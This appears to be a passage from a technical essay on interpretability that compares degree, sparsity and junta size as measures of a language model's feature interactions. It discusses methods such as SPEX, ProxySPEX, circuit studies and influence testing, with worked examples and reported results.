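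Redundancy can produce this kind of blindness in a real network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eleven attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that help a model name the right person in a sentence. Removing the three main heads reduced the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, because backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven changed it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects, 0.67. The effects therefore do not simply add, but this result does not show how high the degree is. If the backups were perfect, removing fewer than all eleven heads would change nothing, and the effect of removal would be an AND of eleven absences.

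Random inputs test the assumption better than small groups do. In *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids*, Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan (2017) repeatedly choose two variables at random and tie them together, making them always equal or always opposite. Once few enough free variables remain, they query the function on every setting of those variables and check whether its degree is at most d. The number of queries depends on d but not on n. The test accepts functions of degree at most d, and it probably rejects a function that differs from every such function on more than a certain fraction of inputs.

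That last condition leaves a gap. An AND of three features differs from every function of degree 2 on at least one-eighth of inputs, so random inputs can reveal the difference. But a practical number of random inputs would almost certainly miss an AND of thirty features, and such rare exceptions matter for a "never" claim.

### Small errors become large

Now suppose that the degree really is 2 but each measurement is slightly wrong. To predict the output with all n features on, we add up all the weights a(T). The output f(ij) for a pair enters this total once. The output f(i) for a single feature enters once with a plus sign, through the feature's own weight, and n − 1 times with a minus sign, through its pairs. The all-off output enters once through the empty group, −n times through the single features and n(n − 1)/2 times through the pairs. Collecting terms gives

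f(all on) = Σ f(ij) − (n − 2) · Σ f(i) + ½(n − 1)(n − 2) · f(∅).

For n = 1,000, the absolute values of these multipliers add up to 499,500 + 998,000 + 498,501 = 1,996,001. If every measurement is off by 0.001 in the worst direction, the prediction is off by about 1,996. *Algorithmic Polynomials* (2018) states a general limit, due to Razborov and Sherstov. If a function of degree d < n stays within ±ε on all inputs with at most d features on, it can reach at most 2^d · C(n,d) · ε when all n are on. The error in a reconstruction is such a function, here with d = 2 and ε = 0.001, so the limit is 1,998.

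Real errors rarely combine this badly. If they are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.001, the prediction has a standard deviation of about 500, nearly all of it from the single all-off measurement. Repeating that measurement until it is practically exact reduces the prediction's standard deviation to about 32, which is still too large to be useful for an output that normally lies between 0 and 1.

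Testing larger groups helps much more. If we divide the 1,000 features into 20 blocks of 50 and switch each block as a unit, the output becomes a function of 20 variables, still with degree at most 2. Then 211 measurements with at most 100 features on are enough to predict the all-on output, and the worst-case error falls from 1,996 to 0.72. *Algorithmic Polynomials* uses this technique to prove a sharper limit for larger test groups. However, the block measurements don't determine the weights of individual pairs, and predicting the output for a different input generally requires a different set of blocks.

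Exceptions can distort the small-group formula as much as noise can. Tsai and colleagues describe a team of eleven people in which any group of two or more produces one unit per member, minus 0.1 for each pair in the group. One person alone produces nothing. The output equals a function of degree 2 on 2,037 of the 2,048 possible groups, but the small-group formula relies on the eleven exceptions. It gives each person a weight of 0 and each pair a weight of 1.9, so it predicts 104.5 units for the whole team, which produces 5.5. Faith-Shap fits all the groups at once and gives weights of 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the underlying 1 and −0.1.

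That fit is easy with eleven people because there are only 2,048 groups. But Bafna and colleagues proved that if a real-valued function agrees with a degree-1 function on most inputs but not all, the number of queries needed to recover the degree-1 function's value at an arbitrary input grows with n. So for large n, reading a few other inputs is not a general way to avoid the exceptions.

### What remains when the degree is low

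A function of low degree can have a very long description, even if it is perfectly accurate. Limiting the degree to two rules out none of the pairs among the 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. PolySAE's count of non-negligible pairs suggests that most pairs have little effect, but that would be a matter of sparsity rather than degree. Low degree also doesn't limit how many features are relevant, since the plain sum has degree one and depends on every feature.

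Knowing all the weights also doesn't make it easy to find out whether the output ever crosses a dangerous threshold. Finding the largest value of a degree-2 function is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. One special case is maximum cut, the problem of splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. If the behaviour of interest is a decision, such as whether the model refuses, that decision can have high degree even when it depends only on whether a low-degree score passes a threshold.

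## The case for sparsity as the measure that matters

A degree-2 function of 1,000 features can have as many as 500,501 terms. Sparsity limits the number of terms directly. If only 100 groups of features have nonzero coefficients, the function is a sum of 100 terms that a person can read in full, even if some groups contain fifty features. Those 100 terms determine the output on all 2^1000 inputs.

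A search limited by group size misses every group above the limit. A search for a few terms of any size has no such cut-off, but it must find them among 2^n possible groups. Writing down one group takes only n bits, one per feature to mark whether it belongs, so 100 unknown groups amount to 100n bits. A sparse Fourier transform is an algorithm that exploits this to recover the whole list from relatively few measurements.

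### Finding one unknown interaction

Suppose f(x) = 5·x2x3x6 is a function of six features. We know that it has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, but not which group of features the coefficient belongs to or what its value is. We measure the output with every feature on, then with one feature off at a time.

| Feature turned off | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
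| Output | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Turning off a feature reverses the sign of every product that contains it and leaves the other products unchanged. The minus signs therefore identify the group as {2, 3, 6}, and the all-on output gives the coefficient, 5. This took seven measurements instead of 64. With n features it takes n + 1, however large the group is.

Small groups need even fewer measurements. Let f be 5 times a single feature out of eight, and number the features in binary from 000 to 111. We turn off all the features whose first digit is 1, then all those whose second digit is 1, then all those whose third digit is 1. If the outputs are −5, −5 and 5, the feature is number 110. Ten such measurements, plus one with every feature on, are enough to find one feature among 1,000.

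For groups of up to t features, the sets to turn off can come from a BCH code, which is a type of error-correcting code. About t·log₂(n) sets are enough. A real function has many small coefficients that disturb the measurements and can make some signs wrong, but decoding still succeeds if the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, for example, a group of three can be decoded despite two wrong signs.

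### Separating several interactions

Let f(x) = 5·x2x3x6 + 2·x1x4. With every feature on, the output is 7, which mixes the two coefficients. To separate them into bins, we make feature 1 follow a master switch y and leave the others on. The output is then 7 when y is on and 3 when y is off. The average of these outputs, 5, is the total of all coefficients whose groups lack feature 1. Half their difference, 2, is the total for groups that contain it.

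We then repeat both measurements with feature 2 turned off. The outputs are −3 and −7, so the average is −5 and half the difference is still 2. Only the first bin changed sign, so feature 2 belongs to the first bin's group and not to the second's. Repeating this for the other features identifies both groups.

The general algorithm uses b master switches and sets each feature to the product of a random selection of them. Substituting these products into x^S gives a product of master switches in which any switch that appears an even number of times cancels. Each group S therefore falls into exactly one of 2^b bins, and the value of a bin is the sum of the coefficients in it. Measuring f on all 2^b settings of the master switches gives the value of every bin.

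If f is sparse and there are enough bins, many bins contain only one large coefficient. Such a bin is easy to recognise, because turning features off changes its sign but not its size. A bin that contains coefficients of 5 and 2 would vary between sizes 7 and 3. Some coefficients will share a bin, so the algorithm repeats the procedure with different random ties. When it identifies a coefficient in one round, it subtracts that coefficient from the bins in the other rounds, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bin. It continues until it finds no new coefficients.

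### SPEX and prompts of 1,000 words

Kang and colleagues built SPEX on this algorithm to explain a language model's response to a single prompt. A feature is one piece of the prompt, such as a word or a sentence, and turning it off means replacing it with a neutral placeholder. The function outputs a number that describes the response, such as the score for "positive" when the model classifies a film review.

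SPEX uses three rounds, 2^8 = 256 bins per round and t = 5, so it needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) model calls, or about 38,000 for 1,000 inputs. For prompts of 467 to 973 inputs, it makes exactly 39,168 calls, because the code has 50 sets to turn off and each round also needs an unshifted measurement. Its computing time grows like sdn, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas methods that try every group up to size d take time of order n^d. With s = 100 terms, groups of up to d = 5 and n = 1,000 inputs, sdn is 500,000 and n^d is 10^15.

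The tests covered 160 film reviews and 100 questions from each of two reading-comprehension collections, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting or sorting the contents of a paragraph. DistilBERT, a small classifier, scored the reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the questions, and the output measured how likely it was to give its original answer. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP and the reviews. For each prompt, Kang and colleagues compared the predictions from the recovered list with the model's outputs on 10,000 masks, each a random choice of which features to hide. R² is the share of the output's variance that the predictions explain. The last column gives the best R² for a method that assigns each feature a single weight and ignores interactions.

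| Prompts | Average terms found | SPEX, R² | Single weights, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

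Kang and colleagues summarise the gain both as about 20 percent and as up to 20 percent for large inputs. SPEX was not consistently more accurate than trying every small group where that was possible. For HotpotQA prompts of 16 to 31 sentences, a fit with all single effects, pairs and triples reached an R² of 0.72, against 0.67 for SPEX. The advantage of SPEX is that it still works at lengths where the other interaction methods are too slow to run.

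The numbers of terms in the table don't measure how sparse the models are. SPEX has only 768 bins in total, so it could never return a list of thousands of terms. As the reviews get longer, it finds fewer terms and explains less of the variance, which suggests that it is missing more. On the longest reviews, 29 percent of the variance remains unexplained, and that could come from a few terms that the decoder missed or from millions of tiny ones. (A function with only two output values and s nonzero coefficients can't have any smaller than 1/s, but these scores are real numbers.)

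SPEX also depends on low degree, because in practice it searches for few terms of small size rather than few terms of any size. Kang and colleagues chose t = 5 because they observed that most interactions involve fewer than five inputs. With that setting, the decoder can't return a group of more than five. Turning off features one at a time would remove this limit, but it would take 768,768 calls for 1,000 inputs and wouldn't protect against wrong signs.

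A short list can help find an error. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, a later article by Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

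The critical review *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) says that SPEX helps detect faulty reasoning but does not show how to improve it. The trolley test only partly answers this criticism, because it changes the prompt, not the model. The review also questions the comparison with human judgement. In HotpotQA, SPEX recovered more of the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary than rival methods did, but the annotators had not indicated how those sentences should combine.

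### Large interactions that come with their subsets

Tens of thousands of calls per prompt are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using a pattern in the interactions that SPEX had found. When a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups made by removing one feature usually have large coefficients too. They checked this on 20 samples from a review task and an image-captioning task, running SPEX until it reached an R² above 0.9 and listing the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80 percent of the smaller groups were also on the list.

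Decision trees learn such patterns easily, because a tree can split on one feature and then refine the prediction with another. ProxySPEX measures the model's output on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are a sequence of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. The Fourier expansion of a tree follows from the expansions of its branches. If the tree first reads x1, and its "on" and "off" branches compute g and h, the whole tree computes

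½(g + h) + ½x1·(g − h).

Applying this rule from the leaves upwards and summing over the trees gives every coefficient exactly. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to preserve accuracy in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues tested this.

For a prompt with 100 inputs, the ProxySPEX experiments used about 1,300 to 5,300 masks, whereas SPEX needs about 20,000. Across four datasets with 60 to 512 inputs, ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs 15 to 25 percent better than a model with only single effects. It reached the same accuracy as SPEX about three times faster with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP, a larger model for images and text.

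Besides sparsity, the trees assume that large interactions come with smaller ones among the same features. Butler and colleagues tested the trees on an artificial function made of ten random five-way parities with no smaller terms, and the trees did poorly, even though the function is extremely sparse and its degree is only five. Part of the subset pattern may also come from the Fourier expansion itself. An AND of five features has 32 equal coefficients, one for each subset, so a model that computed only ANDs would show the pattern even if it had no separate smaller interactions.

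*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) objects that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but uses the product expansion to extract their interactions. This is much faster for deep trees, because the time needed to extract a Fourier expansion can grow like 4 to the power of the depth. ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and scaled to more than 1,000 features.

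ProxySHAP can also estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. But the correction generally assigns a nonzero value to every group up to size k, so the result is no longer sparse. The bound on the correction's variance also grows like n^(k−1) divided by the number of samples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the samples far outnumber n^(k−1). For triples among 1,000 features, that means far more than a million model calls. With long inputs, the choice is therefore between a short list that may be biased and a corrected result that again enumerates every group up to size k.

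### Interactions between attention heads

ProxySPEX also works on parts of a model. Butler and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. They treated the 96 heads in three consecutive layers as features and turned heads off by setting their outputs to zero. The function's output was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They measured this accuracy for 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one processor. They did this separately for the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three.

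They then used the recovered lists to decide which heads to remove, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy than both a method that used only single effects and the best of 5,000 random choices. Butler and colleagues (2026) add that pruning could even improve the model's performance on the task.

In the early layers, heads contributed mostly independently. In deeper layers, interactions accounted for more of the squared coefficients, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Ma and colleagues had found that the effects of autoencoder features were instead closest to additive in late layers. The two results don't conflict, because the studies used different units, tasks and outputs, but they show that how much the parts of a layer interact depends on what counts as a part.

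### Sparsity depends on the coding

The Fourier expansion writes a function as a sum of parities, and the product expansion writes it as a sum of ANDs. To convert one into the other, let zᵢ be 1 when feature i is on and 0 when it is off, so that xᵢ = 2zᵢ − 1. Substituting this into the Fourier expansion and multiplying out gives the weight of each AND:

a(T) = 2^|T| · Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · c(S), summed over all groups S that contain T.

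The number of terms can change enormously in the conversion, as these functions of twenty features show.

| Function of 20 features | Terms in product expansion | Terms in Fourier expansion | Degree | Junta size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, outputs 0 and 1 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |
| Parity, outputs −1 and +1 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| OR, outputs 0 and 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |
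| Sum x1 + ... + x20 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The coding doesn't affect degree or junta size, but "this behaviour has few interactions" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the kind of interaction.

The number of terms in the product expansion depends on which state we label "on". The AND of twenty features is one term, but swapping the labels turns it into "all twenty are off", which needs 1,048,576 terms, one for each subset of the features. In the Fourier expansion, the same swap only changes the signs of some coefficients, so the number of terms stays the same.

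OR is simple to describe, but both expansions make it look about as complicated as a function of twenty features can be. One defence of sparsity is that we should allow whatever type of term makes the list short, since the list is meant to be readable. This is reasonable for explaining a function we already know, but it helps less in a search, because we have to choose the type of term before we know which type will give a short list.

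Low degree limits how much the number of terms can change between codings. A product of at most d variables expands into at most 2^d products in the other coding, so a function with s terms and degree d in one coding has at most s·2^d terms in the other. With 100 terms and degree 5, the limit is 3,200 terms, or 32 times as many. A low-degree function with a manageable list of terms in one coding therefore also has one in the other, which is not guaranteed without a limit on degree.

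Kang and colleagues search for parities because the product expansion amplifies noise. The weight of an AND of ten features is a sum of 1,024 outputs with alternating signs, so independent errors in the outputs produce an error 32 times as large in the weight. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, so the errors tend to cancel. An earlier algorithm from the same group searched for a sparse product expansion and failed in practice for this reason. SPEX finds the parities first, then converts them into ANDs if someone wants that form.

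### Short lists of ANDs and ORs

A separate line of research, centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes language models in terms of AND and OR interactions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, report that a prompt typically yields 50 to 150 of these interactions. They checked this on 20 samples for each of four model-dataset pairs and found that a few interactions were strong and the vast majority were close to zero. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) computed every AND and OR interaction for 100 samples and found typically no more than about 50 important ones per sample.

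These lists are short in absolute terms, but the functions have few inputs. Computing every interaction among n features takes 2^n measurements, so researchers select a few words or phrases as the features. Zhang and colleagues say that fewer than ten text segments are often enough. Nine segments have 511 non-empty groups, and so about 1,000 possible ANDs and ORs. A list of 50 to 150 would contain 5 to 15 percent of them. For reviews of 512 to 1,013 words, SPEX's list contains about one in 10^155 possible terms, though it reproduces the outputs much less accurately.

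The coding is also chosen to make the lists short. For every mask, the method splits the model's score into two parts, writes one as a sum of ANDs and the other as a sum of ORs, and adjusts the split to minimize the total size of all the weights. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the same procedure. To remove noise, Zhang and colleagues also let the method adjust each output by up to 1 percent of the difference between the scores for the full prompt and the fully masked one. The result is a valid short description of the function, but it doesn't show that the function would be equally sparse in a coding fixed beforehand.

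A theorem by Ren and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues restate, shows that the list of ANDs must be short if three conditions hold. The first is low degree, meaning that the model has no interactions above a certain size. The other two are that the model's average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and that it does not fall too sharply when parts are hidden. Zhang and colleagues consider all three plausible for well-trained networks. But the theoretical argument for sparsity assumes low degree, and a model with a rare trigger made of many words could violate that assumption.

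Other findings suggest that many entries on these lists are unstable. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, compared interactions across fifteen open models predicting the same word from the same prompt. Interactions shared by two models usually involved few words and mostly raised the score of the predicted word. Those found in only one model were larger, and their positive and negative effects mostly cancelled. Zhang and colleagues found that the first 1,000 or so steps of fine-tuning removed many large, cancelling interactions of this kind, and that further training added new ones. A complete list for one model could therefore be out of date after modest extra training.

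### From one prompt to a model

SPEX and the AND–OR methods produce a separate function for each prompt, but Olah's "never" claim has to cover all prompts. If the word "never" interacts with "fails" in one review, it may interact with something else in another, and you can't tell this from the first review's list of interactions.

Butler and colleagues have extended the method beyond single prompts. In the study of attention heads, they measured accuracy over 120 questions, so the resulting list describes behaviour on a whole task. In another study, they treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, as features, and turning an image off meant training a network without it. They used results from 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained, each on a random half of the images. For 60 test images, they used ProxySPEX and found pairs of near-duplicate training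 images that were partly redundant and groups from different classes that helped only when combined. The 2026 article lists unifying these three kinds of analysis as an open problem.

Learned features are closer to what an enumeration claim is about. Koromilas and colleagues used PolySAE to search for interactions between them, and found that the strength of a learned interaction had almost no correlation with how often its features occur together (r = 0.06). The short list of strong pairs is therefore less likely to merely reflect common phrases.

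In principle, the sparse Fourier transform could handle a very large dictionary, because the number of model calls grows only with the logarithm of n. At SPEX's settings, the 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet would require about 100,000 calls, while trying every pair would require 5.8 × 10^14. This assumes that a list of about the same length would still be enough, and that a researcher can switch features on and off at random without pushing the model into states that no text would produce.

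Random masks already cause a milder version of that problem in prompts. Almost every random mask of a 1,000-word review hides between 450 and 550 words, so R² measures how well the list predicts the model's response to reviews with about half their words missing. The original input has almost no effect on the average, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues.

This search can miss rare combinations, just as a random test of degree can. If a model behaves dangerously only when twenty particular features are all on, 39,168 random masks have about a 4 percent chance of including one that turns all twenty on. Without such a mask, the search will return an empty list, even though the function has just one term in the product expansion.

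A short list makes the worst case easier to calculate. Butler and colleagues replace each AND in the list with a new 0/1 variable, add constraints that tie it to its features, and use an integer-programming solver to find the mask with the largest predicted output. They report that this takes negligible time compared with calling the model and fitting the trees. But the solver finds the list's maximum, which may differ from the model's.

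Finally, a short list of small groups leaves out most of the features. For the longest reviews, which all have more than 1,000 words, SPEX found an average of 82 terms with at most five words each. That many terms can involve at most 410 words.

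## The case for dependence on few features

Suppose a model's refusals depend only on 20 known features. Those features have 1,048,576 settings, so a researcher can try them all, record each output in a table, and look for any setting that produces a dangerous answer. The researcher can ignore the other features, however many there are.

The table works however the 20 features interact, because even a trigger that requires all 20 at once has its own row. A measurement error of 0.001 stays 0.001, whereas extrapolating from pairs among 1,000 features could turn it into an error of almost 2,000. The largest output is the largest entry in the table. If the behaviour is a decision based on whether a score passes a threshold, the decision may have a higher degree than the score, but it can't depend on any feature that the score doesn't depend on.

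Junta size is also the only one of the three measures that bounds the other two for every real-valued function. A function that depends on k features has degree at most k and sparsity at most 2^k. Junta size and degree don't depend on how the features are coded or how often they are on, but sparsity does.

The table becomes impractical as k grows. At a million model runs per second, 20 features take one second, 40 take about 13 days and 50 take about 36 years. With 200 relevant features, a researcher again needs low degree or sparsity, but only has to consider 19,900 pairs instead of hundreds of trillions.

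### Circuits as claims of few features

Researchers who explain a behaviour by a small circuit claim something close to dependence on few features. They name a few components and report that freezing the rest of the model has little effect.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured this preference as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The circuit could include any neuron in the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects to estimate how much each neuron contributed, and kept the neurons with the highest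 estimates. They then tested this circuit on 40 new pairs, with all other neurons frozen at their average activation.

If m is the average score difference, the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers is

faithfulness = (m(circuit working) − m(all neurons frozen)) / (m(intact model) − m(all neurons frozen)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. If we freeze the circuit and leave the other neurons working, the same calculation should give 0. Averaged over the four patterns, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both values, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. This is a small circuit, since the model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. But faithfulness compares averages, so it could be close to 1 even if the circuit failed on some sentences.

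Other circuits are small enough to draw in full. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. It performs this task almost perfectly when every other node is frozen at its mean activation.

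A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. This happened in both the full model and ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction is stronger evidence than a high recovery score, because it concerns inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

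However, freezing the other components tests them at only one setting, and they are irrelevant only if the output stays the same at every setting. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing components at their mean is an imperfect test.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a stricter test on small image-recognition networks. They let the components outside the circuit take any values they could have when the input image varied within a small region. A verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, checked whether the circuit's output stayed close to the model's. Depending on the dataset, only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found by freezing components at zero or at their mean passed. When Hadad and colleagues built the check into the search, every circuit passed, and the circuits were about the same size as before. On handwritten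 digits they averaged 17 neurons, compared with 19 or 20 for the other methods. This search took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit instead of under a second, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

### Testing whether a feature is relevant

A variable is irrelevant exactly when its influence is zero. We can estimate influence by drawing random inputs, flipping the variable and recording how often the output changes.

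For a two-valued function, suppose the influence is above 0.001. Each test then shows a change with probability above 0.001, so the probability of seeing no change in N tests is below 0.999^N. This is at most 5 percent when

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2.

If the output doesn't change in any of 2,995 tests, an influence above 0.001 is ruled out with 95 percent confidence. Each test runs the model twice. More tests lower the limit but never bring it to zero. A million tests without a change still allow an influence of up to about 0.000003.

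Testing features separately can also miss their joint effect. In a majority vote among 1,000,001 features, each feature has an influence of about 0.0008, but together they determine the output. A better test is to draw a random input, redraw all the features outside the proposed list at once, and compare the two outputs. If the list contains every relevant feature, the output never changes.

For outputs −1 and +1, the probability of a change in this joint test is half the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients on groups that contain at least one redrawn feature. This is at least half the influence of any one of those features. So to rule out an influence above 0.001 for any feature outside the list, we have to rule out a probability of change above 0.0005. That takes 5,990 tests, whether the list omits ten features or 34 million.

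When the output does change, a binary search finds a feature responsible. We take one of the two inputs and switch half of the features on which they differ to their values in the other. The new output must differ from at least one of the two original outputs, so we keep the new input and an original input whose output differs from its own, then repeat with half as many features. With the 33,554,432 features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, this takes at most 25 further measurements. We can then add the feature to the list and test again.

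These tests still miss rare exceptions. In an AND of thirty features, flipping one matters only when the other 29 are on, so each feature has an influence of about one in 537 million. The joint test would almost certainly accept an empty list. (For a real-valued score, the tests limit how often the output changes, but not how large the rare changes are.)

Knowing an upper limit on k in advance would solve this problem for two-valued functions, but that limit is what the researcher wanted to establish. A relevant variable must change the output on at least one of the 2^(k−1) settings of the other k − 1 relevant variables, so its influence is at least 1/2^(k−1). If k is at most 10, every relevant variable has an influence of at least 1/512, so a feature is irrelevant if its influence can be shown to be at most 0.001.

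### Networks built from part of a truth table

A training method can also assume dependence on few variables from the start. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, build a network from T known rows of the truth table of a function of B bits. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Find pairs of known rows that differ in only one variable, and estimate that variable's influence as the share of its pairs with different outputs.
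2. Keep at most K variables with the highest estimates, and make a smaller table by majority vote among the rows that agree on those variables.
3. Use Espresso, a standard program for simplifying logical formulas, to turn the small table into a formula.

Each later round applies these steps to the remaining errors, and its formula marks the inputs on which to reverse the current prediction. Finally, the method translates the combined formula into a neural network, gate by gate.

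The network is guaranteed to match the formula on all 2^B inputs. How well the formula matches the original function is a statistical question. With high probability, the share of wrong rows is at most a constant times

√( m · (2^S + S·log(eB/S) + log(m/δ)) / T ),

where m is the maximum number of rounds and δ is part of the allowed probability of failure. The number of variables B appears only inside a logarithm, so the main cost is 2^S. But this bound assumes that the errors remaining in each round depend on at most S ≤ K variables. It also assumes that the influence estimates are accurate and that the influences of the selected variables are clearly separated from the rest. The proof uses fresh data in every round, whereas the practical method reuses the same data.

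In the experiments, the functions had random outputs on a few relevant variables, so most of those variables had an influence near ½. This makes them much easier to find than the variables in a large AND. With eight relevant variables out of 15, K = 8 and 1,000 of the 32,768 rows, the method was 99.3 percent accurate, compared with 72.7 percent for an ordinary network of the same depth and hidden width. The advantage disappeared when K was too small. With eight relevant variables out of 20, K = 6 and all the rows available, the method reached 91.8 percent and the ordinary network reached 100 percent.

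Accuracy fell to 60.7 percent with eight relevant variables out of 23, K = 6 and 4,000 rows. Ghoukasian and Kratsios attribute this to a shortage of pairs of rows that differ in only one variable, which are used to estimate that variable's influence. On average, 4,000 random rows out of 8.4 million contain only about one such pair per variable. A researcher who can switch a model's features directly can create as many pairs as they need.

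### One behaviour or the whole model

The main objection to relying on junta size is that a general-purpose model as a whole probably depends on nearly all its features. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, roughly 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million respectively activated at least once in ten million tokens. An active feature doesn't necessarily affect the output, but training does little to preserve computations that never affect it.

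Defenders can reply that the claim concerns one behaviour, since Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons are meant to explain verb agreement, not everything Llama can do. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives this reply some support. It compares circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on that task by 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 points, because the tasks shared most of the same blocks. A second method of finding circuits gave differences of 27 points for neurons and 5 for the larger components. Different behaviours therefore seem to depend on different neurons, but largely on the same heads and blocks.

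The same study suggests that even one task may involve many neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani listed the 10 percent of neurons with the highest estimated importance. Neurons that appeared on at least half of the lists typically made up only 3.9 percent of each list. The remaining entries belonged to neurons that each appeared on fewer than half of the lists, so the lists together must contain at least 1.9 times as many different neurons as a single list, and probably many more. Autoencoder features, which they tested in one model, were only slightly more consistent.

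Some of this variation is probably noise. Ten percent of the neurons is more than 22,000 even in the smallest model, and many of them may barely matter. For most tasks, removing the few shared neurons reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random neurons. A small set of shared neurons could therefore account for most of the average score, as in Arora and colleagues' experiment, even if the full set of relevant neurons is large.

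A task may also have several small circuits. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced, one prompt at a time, how three models name the right person in a sentence. No single circuit covered the task, but the circuits fell into a few groups. If there are few groups and each uses few components, the combined list of components is still short.

The claim is easier to defend when it is limited to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presented graphs of the features that contribute to a single output. The largest dictionary had 30 million features, but only about a hundred were active at each token. Removing nine-tenths of the nodes from a graph typically reduced the share of the behaviour it explained by only 20 percent. The remaining graph often still had hundreds of nodes, and it did not show why the model's attention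 heads moved information between particular tokens.

### Few features on each input

A function can depend on few features on each input and still depend on a huge number overall. In the address function, for example, k address bits select one of 2^k data bits. With k = 20, we need to read only 21 variables on any input, but 1,048,596 variables are relevant.

The decision tree depth of a function is the largest number of variables that its best decision tree reads on any input. A tree of depth D has one first question, at most two second questions, at most four third questions, and so on, so it has at most 2^D − 1 questions in total. Each question reads one variable, so a function of depth D depends on at most 2^D − 1 variables, whatever values it outputs. The address function with ten address bits has depth 11 and depends on 1,034 variables, while the limit for that depth is 2,047.

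A certificate is a set of variables whose current values fix the output, whatever the values of the others. The variables that a decision tree reads on an input always form a certificate, but a certificate can be much smaller than the tree's depth. For example, suppose 100 features are divided into ten groups of ten, and the output is 1 when every group has at least one feature on and 0 otherwise. One "on" feature from each group certifies an output of 1, and one group with all its features off certifies an output of 0, so ten features are always enough. But a decision tree may have to read all 100. If the first nine features it reads in each group are off and the tenth is on, the output remains uncertain until it reads the last feature.

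Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, proved that if every input to a two-valued function has a certificate of at most C variables, the function has at most 4^C/2 relevant variables. For C = 10, the limit is 524,288 variables. Short certificates therefore limit junta size, but the limit quickly becomes too large to be useful as C grows.

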